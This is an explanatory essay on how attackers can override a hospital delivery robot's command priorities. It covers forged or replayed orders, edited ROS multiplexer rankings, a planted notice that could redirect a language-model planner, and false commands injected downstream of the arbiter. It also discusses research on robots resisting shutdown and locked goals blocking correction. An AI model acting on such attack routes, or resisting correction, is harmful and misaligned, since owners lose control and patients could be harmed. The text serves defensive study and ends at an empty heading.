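# How outsiders can override a robot's priorities, and the defences against it

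## What a robot's priority ordering is and how it can be overridden

An autonomous mobile robot takes commands from several sources. A dispatcher sends it jobs from a screen, a member of staff may steer it by hand, its navigation software continuously issues driving commands, and protective devices can halt it. The robot's priority ordering is the ranking that determines which command prevails when two conflict. Engineers write such rankings as tables of numbers, build them into wiring or, where a language model plans the robot's actions, train them into the model. An outsider who gets around the ranking can make the robot do things its owner never ordered, sometimes without any motor or sensor malfunctioning.

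*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital delivery robot that could face this problem. An operator authorises it to carry one package of medicine, P1, from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package for another or deliver to a different station. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or planted. Driving to Station 103 involves no collision or speeding, so a check on the driving alone would find nothing wrong.

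### From the operator's screen to the motors

The operator picks the package, pick-up point, destination and deadline on a screen, and the software puts these into a message. It sends the message to the robot over the hospital's wireless network, perhaps through a server that assigns jobs to a whole fleet. The documentation of Nav2, open-source navigation software for robots, describes two designs for such fleets. In the first, a central dispatcher tracks each robot's position, battery and current task and sends out one unit of work at a time. In the second, the robot carries most of that logic itself. In the first design, whoever controls the dispatcher controls the instructions of every robot in the building.

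On the robot, the message reaches the planner, which turns a goal into a sequence of actions. The planner is now often a language model, and it might output "drive to Desk A, take P1, drive to Station 101, release P1". Motors cannot execute text, so Chepuri and Srivastava put an action translator between the planner and the controller. The translator turns each step into a call that the rest of the software accepts. For example, "drive to Station 101" becomes a position on the robot's map.

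Nav2 can take over at this point. A client program sends the position as a request, and Nav2 sends back progress reports, such as the distance still to go, until the robot arrives or gives up. One part of Nav2 computes a path across a costmap, which is a grid whose cells record free space, obstacles and areas the sensors have not yet covered. Another part follows the path and keeps recomputing how fast the base should move and turn. A smoother can then even out the stream: the documentation of ROS's *nav2 velocity smoother* gives the example of a path follower that issues 20 commands a second and a smoother that raises this to 100. (ROS is the Robot Operating System, a set of open-source libraries through which the parts of a robot's software exchange messages.)

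An arbiter, in software or hardware, then applies the priority ordering and passes on one command. If a nurse uses a joystick to move the robot out of a doorway while the navigation software is also sending speed commands, the wheels can follow only one stream at a time. The ROS package twist_mux gives each input a priority from 0 to 255 and forwards commands from the highest-priority input that is still sending and that no lock has blocked. In its example configuration, the joystick has priority 100, a keyboard 90 and autonomous navigation 10, so the robot follows the nurse's joystick.

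Finally, the low-level controller converts the winning speed into electrical signals for the motors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety in robots that run on learned models. It places the boundary between software and hardware at this stage, at the device drivers and low-level wiring such as the CAN bus, a shared cable that cars also use.

By the time a command reaches the arbiter, it consists only of a forward speed and a turning rate, without the package, the destination or the operator's name. The arbiter can therefore pass on the commands for a flawless drive to Station 103 without breaking any of its rules, whoever ordered the drive and whatever the robot is carrying.

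### The hospital robot's ranking

The ordering ranks goals, operator instructions and safety constraints. A goal is the outcome the planner is set to achieve, in this case having P1 at Station 101 before 14:30. An operator instruction is a command from a person or system entitled to direct the robot. It may set, change or cancel a goal, as when a pharmacist notices a labelling error and calls P1 back. A safety constraint is a limit, such as a maximum speed near people, that every action must respect whatever the goal or instruction.

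A reasonable ordering for this robot, from the highest rank to the lowest, would be:

1. Emergency stop: someone presses the red button on the robot and the motors lose power.
2. Safety constraints: the robot stays under its speed limit and does not drive into people or objects.
3. Manual control: a trained member of staff steers with the joystick.
4. Operator instructions: the pharmacy's screen sets, changes or cancels a delivery.
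5. The current goal: P1 goes to Station 101 before 14:30.
6. Background routines: the robot returns to its charging dock when no job is waiting.

An operator cannot lift the speed limit by telling the robot to hurry, because rank 2 takes priority over rank 4. Joystick commands take priority over the delivery but not over the speed limit. Another hospital might set different priorities, for instance by letting trained staff move the robot slowly past an obstacle that the sensors report but nobody can see.

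The printed notice is not on the list. It is an observation, which the robot may use to plan but not to change its goal. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, the acceptable responses are to stop, ask the operator what to do, or accept a new destination that the operator has properly issued. The planner must not treat text it has read as new permission.

In practice, the six ranks may be spread across several parts of the system. The red button may act through wiring, the choice between joystick and navigation may sit in the arbiter's configuration file, and the rule that a new instruction replaces the old goal may exist only in the planner or the dispatcher's software. The ordering is then only as secure as the weakest of these parts, and the method of attack depends on which part is targeted.

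### Authentication, authorisation and replay

Authentication means checking who sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it to include both verifying the identity of a user, process or device and providing assurance about the source and integrity of information. Authorisation means checking that the sender is entitled to order this particular action. This is close to one of NIST's definitions of *authorization*, the process of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity.

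A robot can authenticate a sender without checking what that sender is authorised to do, because the two checks need different information. A cryptographic key is enough to show that a message came from a particular tablet. Hospital policy determines whether that tablet may redirect medicine, and somebody has to write the policy down, keep it current and build a check against it into the command path. Otherwise, the robot treats every sender it recognises as a full operator. Suppose the hospital gives a cleaner a tablet so that she can ask robots to move aside, and someone borrows it and sends P1 to Station 103. The robot verifies the tablet, finds the message intact and drives to Station 103.

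The reverse arrangement is worse than useless, since a list of permissions protects nothing when anyone can claim a name on the list.

In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. NIST's *replay attack* entry describes capturing transmitted authentication or access control information and retransmitting it to produce an unauthorised effect. The attacker doesn't need a key or any understanding of the message. If someone records Monday's genuine order to take a package to Station 103 and sends it again on Tuesday, the robot can verify the sender and the contents even though the order was meant for Monday. Putting an expiry time or a one-time number in each message helps. But Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a one-time number gives no protection if the robot loses its record of the numbers it has already accepted, which might happen after a crash.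 They also tie each order to one robot, because otherwise a valid order for a small delivery robot might work on a stronger machine with the same software.

Physical safety needs a separate check from authorisation. Chepuri and Srivastava write safety as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 when action a is safe in state s of the robot and its surroundings. An action is authorised when it belongs to a set Π_M(s, t), where t is the time and M is the mission, a structured list, signed by the operator, of permitted actions, objects, places and times. Authorisation therefore depends explicitly on the time, while safety does not. Driving up to Station 101 is as safe at 14:40 as at 14:20, but by 14:40 the operator's permission has expired.

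### Four ways to override the ordering

The most direct way to override a robot's priorities is to send a command in a higher-ranked sender's name. A multiplexer like twist_mux assigns priority numbers to input channels, not to the people or programs behind them, so any program that can write to the joystick's channel gets the joystick's priority of 100. Higher up the command path, someone on the hospital network could send a message in the name of the pharmacy's screen and change the destination to Station 103. These examples assume that the attacker controls a device that can reach the robot's network or radio link, and that either the identity check is missing or the attacker has a stolen password, a stolen key or a recording that the robot still accepts. The attacker doesn't have to change the robot's own software. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues,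 2019), a draft catalogue of threats to robots built from communicating components, lists two forms of this attack. In one, a component inside the robot uses a false identity, and in the other, the attacker gains access without authentication to the interface through which phone apps and cloud services send commands.

An attacker can also change the stored ranking instead of the commands. If someone edits the arbiter's configuration so that navigation outranks the joystick, the robot keeps driving when the nurse in the doorway pushes the stick. This kind of attack is hard to spot from the message traffic because every message after the edit may be genuine. The attacker needs write access to the ranking, for example through an administrator's account, the service that delivers software updates, or physical access to the robot's disk. How soon the change takes effect depends on the arbiter.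 The twist_mux package reads its settings at launch, whereas the file behind ROS's *yocs cmd vel mux*, another multiplexer for speed commands, can be reloaded while the robot is running. Safety constraints can be vulnerable in the same way. Moulard and colleagues note that robots usually keep their joint limits in a model file, and that an attacker who removes those limits could destroy the robot. If part of the ranking is in a language model's weights, tampering with the training data or an update can have much the same effect.

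False information leaves the robot's ranking intact but causes it to select the wrong action. If an attacker corrupts the robot's position estimate so that it reads Station 101 when the robot is at Station 103, the planner releases P1 at the wrong desk while still following its goal. The attacker does not need access to the command link, only control of something the robot perceives, such as an object in the corridor or a signal aimed at a sensor, or of a software component that reports on the surroundings. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows whatever object a third-party tracking program detects. Whoever controls the tracker can steer the robot by misreporting where the object is. Safety constraints do not prevent such attacks, and attackers can even exploit them. Feng and colleagues describe a laser pulse that creates a phantom obstacle and so triggers an emergency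 brake, and they observe that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perceptual failure without an attacker.

The notice about Station 103 could count as either impersonation or false information. If the planner treats it as a report that a station has closed, it is a factual claim that may be false. If the planner treats it as an order, whoever wrote the notice has gained the operator's rank without forging any message. It belongs with false information here because the attacker controls only what appears in the camera's view.

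The remaining route bypasses the arbiter. A device on the robot's internal wiring could send wheel speeds straight to the motor controller, and the robot would keep driving even while the arbiter was selecting a halt. Feng and colleagues describe a similar attack through the messaging software, in which an unauthenticated program joins the robot's internal network and issues a false speed setting that takes the motors outside their safe range. These attacks assume control of a component, cable or network connection downstream of the point where the ranking applies. That control can be easier to gain than it sounds, because robot components generally communicate over a shared bus, which Moulard and colleagues note may be reachable from outside the robot. If the arbiter's inputs and output share a bus without access controls, an attacker who reaches the bus can send false commands at the output,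 where they don't have to compete on rank. The red button would still stop the robot if it cuts motor power, but not if it only sends a message to the arbiter, which the false commands bypass.

The four attackers need very different things. One needs a sheet of paper and a place to hang it, while another needs perhaps ten minutes alone with the robot. Moulard and colleagues roughly compare threats by scoring each from 5 to 15 on damage, repeatability, ease, number of people affected and ease of discovery. Unauthorised changes to configuration and unauthorised writing to a communication channel score 15, access without authentication to the remote interface scores 11, and a false component identity scores 10. These scores are judgements from a draft about robots in general, and a hospital with a well-guarded network and an unlocked storeroom might reasonably reverse some of the rankings.

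Any claim that a defence works depends on which of these attackers it assumes. Chepuri and Srivastava assume an attacker who controls every unauthenticated input, can replay old orders and dictates whatever the language-model planner proposes. This attacker does not hold the operator's signing key and cannot alter the clock, the low-level controller, the robot's estimate of its own state or the component that checks authority. The attacker also cannot insert commands after the point of enforcement, so they do not try to prove that the defence stops a device planted on the motor wiring.

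## Goals, operator instructions and safety constraints

Goals, operator instructions and safety constraints act on different parts of a robot's decision. If the hospital robot reaches a junction while carrying P1, it can turn left towards Station 101, turn right towards Station 103, or wait. Safety constraints remove options. If a patient is standing in the left-hand corridor, the robot can't drive left at full speed, however urgent the delivery. The robot scores the remaining options by how well each serves its goal of getting P1 to Station 101 before 14:30. An operator instruction changes that goal. If an instruction from the pharmacy's screen switches the destination to Station 103, turning right goes from the worst option to the best.

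The robot picks the action a with the highest score U_g(s, a) among those that satisfy S(s, a) = 1, where s is the current state, g is the goal, and S is the safety function from Chepuri and Srivastava. An instruction replaces g with a new goal g′ and leaves U, S and the search for the best action unchanged.

A hijacker who gets a false instruction accepted therefore doesn't need to understand how the robot navigates, because its map, obstacle avoidance and replanning all still work. If a trolley blocks the corridor to Station 103, the robot looks for another route. Every improvement to the planner also makes the robot better at carrying out the false instruction. Monitoring for failed deliveries won't reveal the hijacking, because the robot judges success by the false instruction and reports a successful delivery when it reaches Station 103.

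### When delivery can outbid safety

The formula above uses safety as a filter. An alternative is to give safety and delivery weights, add them into a single score and pick the option with the highest score. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a training method for strict priorities, methods that learn several objectives usually merge them into one number and so disregard explicit priorities.

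In this invented example, a crowd of visitors fills the corridor at 14:20. The robot can wait, take a long way round and arrive late, or drive through the crowd. It loses 2,000 points for a collision, so a 1% chance of one lowers its expected score by 20 points. It gets half the delivery's value for arriving late and nothing for waiting.

| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Share of delivery value earned | Total if delivery is worth 10 | Total if delivery is worth 100 |
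|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Long way round | 0% | Half | 5 | 50 |
| Through the crowd | 1% | All | −10 | 80 |

Under the weighted sum, the robot takes the long way round when delivery is worth 10 points and goes through the crowd when it is worth 100. The switch comes at 40 points, and raising the collision penalty tenfold only moves it to 400. A strict, or lexicographic, ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Under this ordering, the robot compares the chance of a collision first, finds a tie between waiting and the long way round, and uses delivery to break the tie. It takes the long way round whether the delivery is worth 10 points or a million.

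This difference matters to an attacker because, under a weighted sum, anyone who can mark a job as urgent may be able to make it outweigh the safety penalty without changing any safety settings. A pharmacist who marks every job urgent could do the same by accident.

Weights can imitate a strict ordering if every cost is a whole number with a known maximum. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives the construction, which treats the costs as digits of a single number. If risk and lateness both run from 0 to 9, the robot can minimise 10 × risk + lateness. It will then choose a risk of 3 with a lateness of 9, which scores 39, over a risk of 4 with no lateness, which scores 40. The guarantee fails if a cost exceeds its maximum. If someone slips in a lateness of 15 for the lower-risk option, its score rises to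 45 and the robot chooses the riskier one. The code that rejects out-of-range values is therefore part of the safety system, though probably nobody has labelled it that way.

Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score can represent a strict priority ordering of costs that vary continuously, such as distance and time. Roughly, the first cost alone uses up every value the score can take, leaving none to record differences in the second. A planner therefore has to keep the costs separate.

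A robot that ranks routes strictly by clearance from obstacles will almost never find two exactly tied, so it would choose on clearance alone and might drive an extra 50 metres to gain a millimetre. Razzaq and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε. Their planner keeps every route whose first cost is within ε of the best, then picks the one with the lowest second cost. An attacker who inflates the delivery reward can then add at most ε of risk to any one decision, though these increases could add up over a day's driving.

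A tolerance causes more trouble when there are three or more ranks. Suppose the robot ranks risk, then lateness, then battery use. A route slightly riskier than the minimum passes the risk filter and is very quick. The robot then judges lateness against that route, and rejects as too late the route that a strict ordering would have chosen. It may end up with a route whose battery use is arbitrarily bad. The hospital robot's ordering has six ranks, so its designers can't assume that small tolerances produce small errors.

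### What a strict ordering commits the robot to

Ordinary expected-utility theory assumes that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. This assumption, called continuity, allows a single number to represent preferences. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of catastrophe, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They prove that such preferences need two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected reward given safety, compared in that order.

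If the axiom is taken literally, the hospital robot has a strong reason to stay on its charger, because every drive carries some chance of hitting someone and no delivery can compensate for that risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict orderings suit only objectives that designers refuse to trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

A constraint with a threshold lets the robot leave its charger. The robot removes every option whose risk exceeds a limit δ, then maximises delivery among the rest. With δ at 0.5%, driving through the crowd is ruled out at any delivery value. However, the robot ignores risk below the limit, so it would accept a 0.4% chance of a collision to save a few seconds. In a path-planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues show that a threshold above zero allows a shortcut through the unsafe area, much as a penalty does, while a strict ordering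 or a threshold of zero keeps the path out of it. They also note that if the limit applies to average risk over many runs, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. A hospital might find random choices hard to explain after an accident.

A speed limit is simpler than any of these because the robot can measure its speed directly instead of estimating a probability. It is therefore a good candidate for a fixed constraint outside the planner, where engineers can enforce it mathematically.

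A strict order of priorities can also weaken when a robot learns its behaviour. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that maximise one reward and then a second without giving up any of the first, and proved that they converge to policies with the intended ordering. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, apply the idea to learning from recorded data, so the robot doesn't have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them. They first train a network to reduce penalties for unsafe behaviour and then fine-tune the same network for performance.

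The fine-tuning could erase what the network learned about safety, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty whose weight rises automatically whenever the safety cost exceeds its budget. They report fewer safety violations than methods that optimise performance under a constraint. But they assume, on empirical grounds, that the network keeps its safe behaviour through the fine-tuning, so their method offers a weaker guarantee than a filter that removes the unsafe option every time.

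### Asimov's laws and the question of whose orders count

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", are an early example of a strict ordering of a robot's priorities. A robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders from human beings, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

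The law of obedience covers orders from "human beings" but doesn't rank the people who give them. A visitor who tells the hospital robot to take P1 to Station 103 therefore has the same authority as the pharmacist. The ban on harm might prevent the diversion, but only if the robot can work out that a patient at Station 101 needs the medicine. If the pharmacist and the visitor give opposite orders, the laws don't specify which one the robot should follow. Because self-protection ranks below obedience, any passer-by could also order the robot to drive itself down the stairs, as long as this wouldn't injure anyone.

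In 2009 the computer scientist Robin Murphy and the human-factors researcher David Woods proposed three alternative laws of responsible robotics. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles. The third requires that a robot have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and without breaking the other two laws.

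Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov had made the robot responsible for safety, although the law treats a robot as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable. They also doubted that robots could recognise people reliably or follow open-ended conversation. Language-model planners have since weakened the doubt about conversation, but because robots can now understand strangers' orders too, the unanswered question of who may give orders has become more pressing.

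Under their law of roles, a robot might ignore a hacker completely and answer an order beyond the speaker's authority by asking for a superior's confirmation. Even someone with a legitimate role wouldn't have unlimited control. Software may refuse a pilot's command that would take the aircraft outside safe flight, and since the 1960s engineers have been able to build robots that a person steers but that will not drive into an obstacle. The hospital robot's priorities likewise put the speed limit above the joystick.

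*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) criticises both Asimov's laws and Murphy and Woods's for assuming that a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on human and machine together. The criticism fits Asimov's laws better, because Murphy and Woods's first law applies to the humans. A robot that answers people according to their roles must still judge who is speaking. Murphy and Woods's laws leave open how it should do this, and a uniform or a confident voice is easy to imitate.

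### Orders as commands and orders as evidence

Asimov's robots must obey a person's orders. A robot could instead treat an order as evidence of what the person wants, an idea that two papers with some of the same authors express mathematically.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a human to permit it or press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, but it has only an uncertain estimate of that value.

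In the hospital robot's case, suppose there is an 80% chance that P1 is the right package, which makes delivery worth 10, and a 20% chance that it carries the wrong label, which makes delivery worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a pharmacist who always stops bad deliveries and permits good ones is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the robot gains 4 points over acting at once by leaving its off switch alone.

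Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other choices if the human always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows for both good and bad outcomes. Fallible humans complicate this. For a bell-shaped estimate with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human permits it, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain or the human has good judgement, and more reason to ignore the human when it is confident. One example in the paper is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would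 be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the problem to many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a delivery robot might include speed and distance from people. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer the weights from the orders.

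A robot that follows every order can do no better than the person who gives them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the best average estimate of the weights does at least as well as one that follows every order. They also prove that following every order is optimal only if the human never makes mistakes. As the estimate improves, the robot ends up following only the right orders.

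That result assumes the robot's list of features is complete. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose lists left out something the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that just followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient and did less damage than leaving out relevant ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience. One way is to have the robot give its features the weights that make the observed orders most probable. If the size of the weights is capped, such a robot follows its first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice.

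### What a forged order does

Both papers assume that the orders come from the person the robot serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closest to modelling an outsider with a switch that goes off at random, as if struck by lightning. But their models can be extended to include an attacker.

The literal robot is simple to analyse. A forged order to take P1 to Station 103 takes full effect immediately. A genuine order reversing it does too, if somebody notices the forgery in time to send one.

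A robot that treats orders as evidence responds to a new order according to the orders it has already received. Early on it may be just as easy to hijack, because some pharmacist could plausibly want P1 at Station 103, and the most-probable-weights robot assumes a first order is sound. After 200 genuine deliveries to Station 101, a single forged order might not outweigh the record, but a genuine order to deliver elsewhere because Station 101 had closed would look just as odd. Forged orders can also do lasting damage, because each one the robot accepts as evidence shifts its estimate of what the pharmacist wants, and the error affects later decisions that the attacker has no part in.

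The off-switch model shows that forged answers can remove a robot's reason to defer. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 8 and acting at once was worth 4. Suppose a fraction f of the answers come from an attacker who stops good deliveries and permits bad ones. Those answers are worth 0.2 × (−20) = −4 on average, so waiting is now worth 8(1 − f) − 4f = 8 − 12f. Once f exceeds one third, the robot does better by acting at once.

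A robot that correctly allows for that much forgery would therefore ignore its off switch, even when the real pharmacist presses it. If its designers assume that nobody forges answers, it waits and the attacker decides. Better inference about preferences doesn't solve this problem, because the robot still can't reliably tell the pharmacist's answers from the attacker's. If it could, it could discard the forgeries and recover the full value of waiting whenever the pharmacist answers.

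### Resistance to change and correction by the owner

Making the robot's goal hard to change can block legitimate corrections as well as attacks. Once P1 is on board, the robot could refuse every new destination until it reaches Station 101. The printed notice, the borrowed tablet and the replayed order would all fail, but the pharmacist would also be unable to recall P1 after she notices the wrong label.

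A robot can also resist being switched off without anyone designing it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal, since a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. A general planner with access to the robot's settings might be able to act on that incentive, but a program that only searches for routes cannot. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

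A robot that is overconfident about its goal is hard to correct, while uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. But too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its usefulness, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

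Another weakness of locking a goal is that it preserves whichever goal was set last, even if an attacker set it. If an attacker sends the robot to Station 103 before the goal is locked, the robot will keep going there even when the pharmacist tries to redirect it.

So the hospital has to decide who may make each kind of change to the robot's goal, not just how strongly the robot should resist change. The pharmacist may need to recall P1 or send it elsewhere. A nurse at Station 101 may need authority to postpone the delivery but not to redirect it. Anyone in the corridor should be able to stop the robot in an emergency, even though this lets a malicious visitor delay the medicine. When a language model does the planning, its developers must similarly decide which sources of instructions should outrank others.

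Giving too few people authority over the robot also causes problems. If only one pharmacist can recall a package, most attackers are shut out, but the night shift can't recall one either. The hospital will need deputies, and each deputy has an account that someone could steal.

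## How robot software chooses between competing commands

Once the hospital has decided who may direct the robot, the robot's software has to apply that decision to messages, several of which may arrive in the same tenth of a second. With many arbiters, an attacker only has to get past a check on the channel a message came through, while some arbiters also check a credential that the sender must hold. The priority ranking may be set in wiring or in a file, or it may change whenever a new user takes over. An edit to the ranking may need a restart or take effect while the robot is driving.

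### Subsumption

In mobile robots of the early 1980s, sensors usually fed a map, the map fed a planner and the planner fed the motors. Every link in this chain had to exist before the robot could move. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. His lowest layer, level 0, keeps the robot from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable. He listed further levels, up to level 7, for mapping, tasks with particular objects and plans that change the world. He called the design a subsumption architecture because higher layers can take over the roles of lower ones.

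The layers consist of small modules joined by wires. Each module reads the latest message on each input wire, runs a short program and puts messages on its output wires. Modules do not acknowledge the messages they receive, and messages often get lost. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by suppression or inhibition. In suppression, a wire from the higher layer connects to a lower module's input, and its message replaces the usual input for a preset time. In inhibition, the wire connects to the module's output, and its message blocks that output for a preset time.

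On Brooks's robot, twelve sonar sensors feed level 0, the lowest layer of control. The software treats each detected object as a repelling force, and a module called Runaway sends a command to turn away when the combined force becomes significant. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal if an object is directly ahead. Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which adjusts that heading to steer away from obstacles. Avoid's commands suppress Runaway's at the input to the module that turns the robot, so the higher layer replaces part of the lower layer's obstacle avoidance whenever the robot wanders.

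Brooks's robot stays safe because Avoid itself takes obstacles into account. When a sonar error produced a goal on the far side of a wall, the robot usually stopped short of the wall and later looked for another goal. But if an engineer replaced Avoid with a module that ignored obstacles, the wiring would let the new module's commands suppress Runaway's just as effectively. In the design Brooks describes, Collide would still halt the robot because no wire from the higher layers suppresses its halt signal, but an engineer could add one.

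The hospital robot puts safety constraints above delivery, whereas Brooks's scheme would reverse that order. Collision avoidance would be at the bottom, where higher layers could suppress it, and delivery would be added later, perhaps at level 5 or 6. His scheme does handle software failures well, because a higher layer holds control only while it keeps sending messages. If the delivery planner fails, the robot goes back to wandering and avoiding people.

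In subsumption, a module accepts any message that arrives on its wire without checking who sent it. Where the wires end determines the ranking, and Brooks calls the layout of the network "relatively fixed". To change the ranking, someone would have to edit the wire definitions in the program. If Brooks had reached his long-term goal of building the architecture in custom chips, they would have had to replace the chips. But most of the processing ran on a separate computer that exchanged data with the robot by radio, so anyone able to forge a motor command on that link would have bypassed every layer.

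People could also steer the robot without sending it any commands. With only level 0 running, it sat in open space and moved away from anything that approached. Brooks found that two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives.

### Numbered priorities and timeouts

ROS multiplexers set priorities with numbers instead of wiring. Kmak's *twist_mux_controller* documents a multiplexer that the robot maker Husarion released in April 2026. The example configuration has three inputs: manual control at priority 100, autonomous navigation at 10 and an unknown source at 1. Each has a timeout of 0.2 seconds. As in twist_mux, the multiplexer passes on commands from the active input with the highest priority, and an input that sends nothing for longer than its timeout is inactive until it sends again.

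Suppose an unidentified program sends speed commands to the hospital robot throughout. Navigation sends commands from 1 second until the robot reaches Station 101 at 6 seconds. A nurse steers with the joystick from 3 to 4 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Inputs that are sending | Input in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1 to 3 | Unknown, autonomous | Autonomous |
| 3 to 4 | Unknown, autonomous, manual | Manual |
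| 4 to 4.2 | Unknown, autonomous | Manual, although the nurse has let go |
| 4.2 to 6 | Unknown, autonomous | Autonomous |
| 6 to 6.2 | Unknown | Autonomous, although it has stopped sending |
| After 6.2 | Unknown | Unknown |

During each 0.2-second gap, lower-ranked commands stay blocked and the wheels may carry on with the last command they received. PAL Robotics' *Teleop* describes a similar limit for that company's robots, which stop if no new speed command arrives within 0.5 seconds. A longer timeout copes better with a patchy wireless link, but it also lets the robot follow an outdated command for longer. In twist_mux, an input with a timeout of zero never expires, so a joystick with that setting could keep navigation blocked long after the nurse put it down.

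The unknown source has the lowest priority but still controls the robot twice. After 6.2 seconds, the robot may be standing at Station 101 with P1 still on board, and the unknown source can drive it away. A low priority limits when a source can drive the robot, but not where or how fast. On PAL Robotics' robots, the input the company suggests for custom programs has the lowest priority, and commands sent through it get no obstacle avoidance.

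An attacker who can write to the manual channel doesn't have to wait for a gap. *Program Listing for File topic_handle.hpp* (Fernandez, Gevatter and colleagues, 2020) shows that when twist_mux receives a speed command, it records the time, stores the command and forwards it if its input wins, without checking the sender. If forged joystick commands arrive while the nurse is steering, both streams have priority 100 and the multiplexer forwards them both, so each new message overrides the one before. Kmak's controller publishes the name of the input in control, which would help an engineer notice the unknown source at 6.2 seconds, but the name published for forged joystick commands would be "manual".

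Because twist_mux records when a command arrives, a joystick command recorded on Monday and replayed on Tuesday counts as fresh. PAL Robotics adds a later check in the wheel controller, which requires a timestamp on each command and validates it. This check is meant to stop the robot from executing outdated commands, but it does little against forgery, because an attacker who writes a new command can also give it a current timestamp.

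Two inputs can also have the same priority, and Kmak warns that the choice between them is then arbitrary. The twist_mux manual by Fernandez and Gevatter Pujals also advises against shared priorities, but its example gives a priority of 100 to both a joystick and a tablet. In a hospital with that configuration, anyone who picked up the tablet could send the robot commands with the same priority as those from the nurse at the joystick.

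### What a lock changes

Besides speed commands, twist_mux accepts locks, which are channels that carry only "true" or "false". According to ROS's *twist_mux::TwistMux Class Reference*, twist_mux finds the highest-priority active lock, then picks the highest-priority input that the lock doesn't mask. A lock masks every input with a lower priority than its own, but not those with equal priority.

Suppose the hospital adds a pause lock with priority 100 and switches it on before the events in the table begin. The lock blocks navigation, at priority 10, and the unknown source, at 1. It doesn't block the joystick, which is also at 100, so only the nurse's commands between 3 and 4 seconds reach the wheels. A lock at 101 would block those too. Fernandez and Gevatter Pujals chose 100 for their example lock so that joystick commands would still get through.

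Engineers also have to choose what happens when the program behind a lock crashes. If the lock has a timeout, Fernandez and colleagues' code treats silence as "true", so a crash pauses the robot. A network fault can also pause it, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. If the timeout is zero, the last value stays in force, so a pause button whose program crashed after sending "false" does nothing when pressed. Both locks in the manual's example have a timeout of zero.

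Locks have the same weakness as speed commands, because the code doesn't check who sent the "true" or "false". A program that can write to the pause channel can cancel a pause that a nurse set. ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, has optional security features that can restrict who writes to a channel, but they work outside the multiplexer.

An attacker who edits the ranks in twist_mux's settings file also has to get the program restarted. On PAL Robotics' machines, a user can add a personal configuration file that overrides the company's defaults. The file takes effect when the user restarts the joystick software and applies at every later start until somebody deletes it. Santos Simon's *yocs cmd vel mux* doesn't need a restart, and it includes a script that accepts the name of a replacement file.

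A February 2026 release of *twist_mux*, by Lee, Deray and colleagues, added warnings when the software validates priorities, according to its changelog. These warnings may catch a mistyped number, but they can't catch a valid number that an attacker chose.

### Spot's lease

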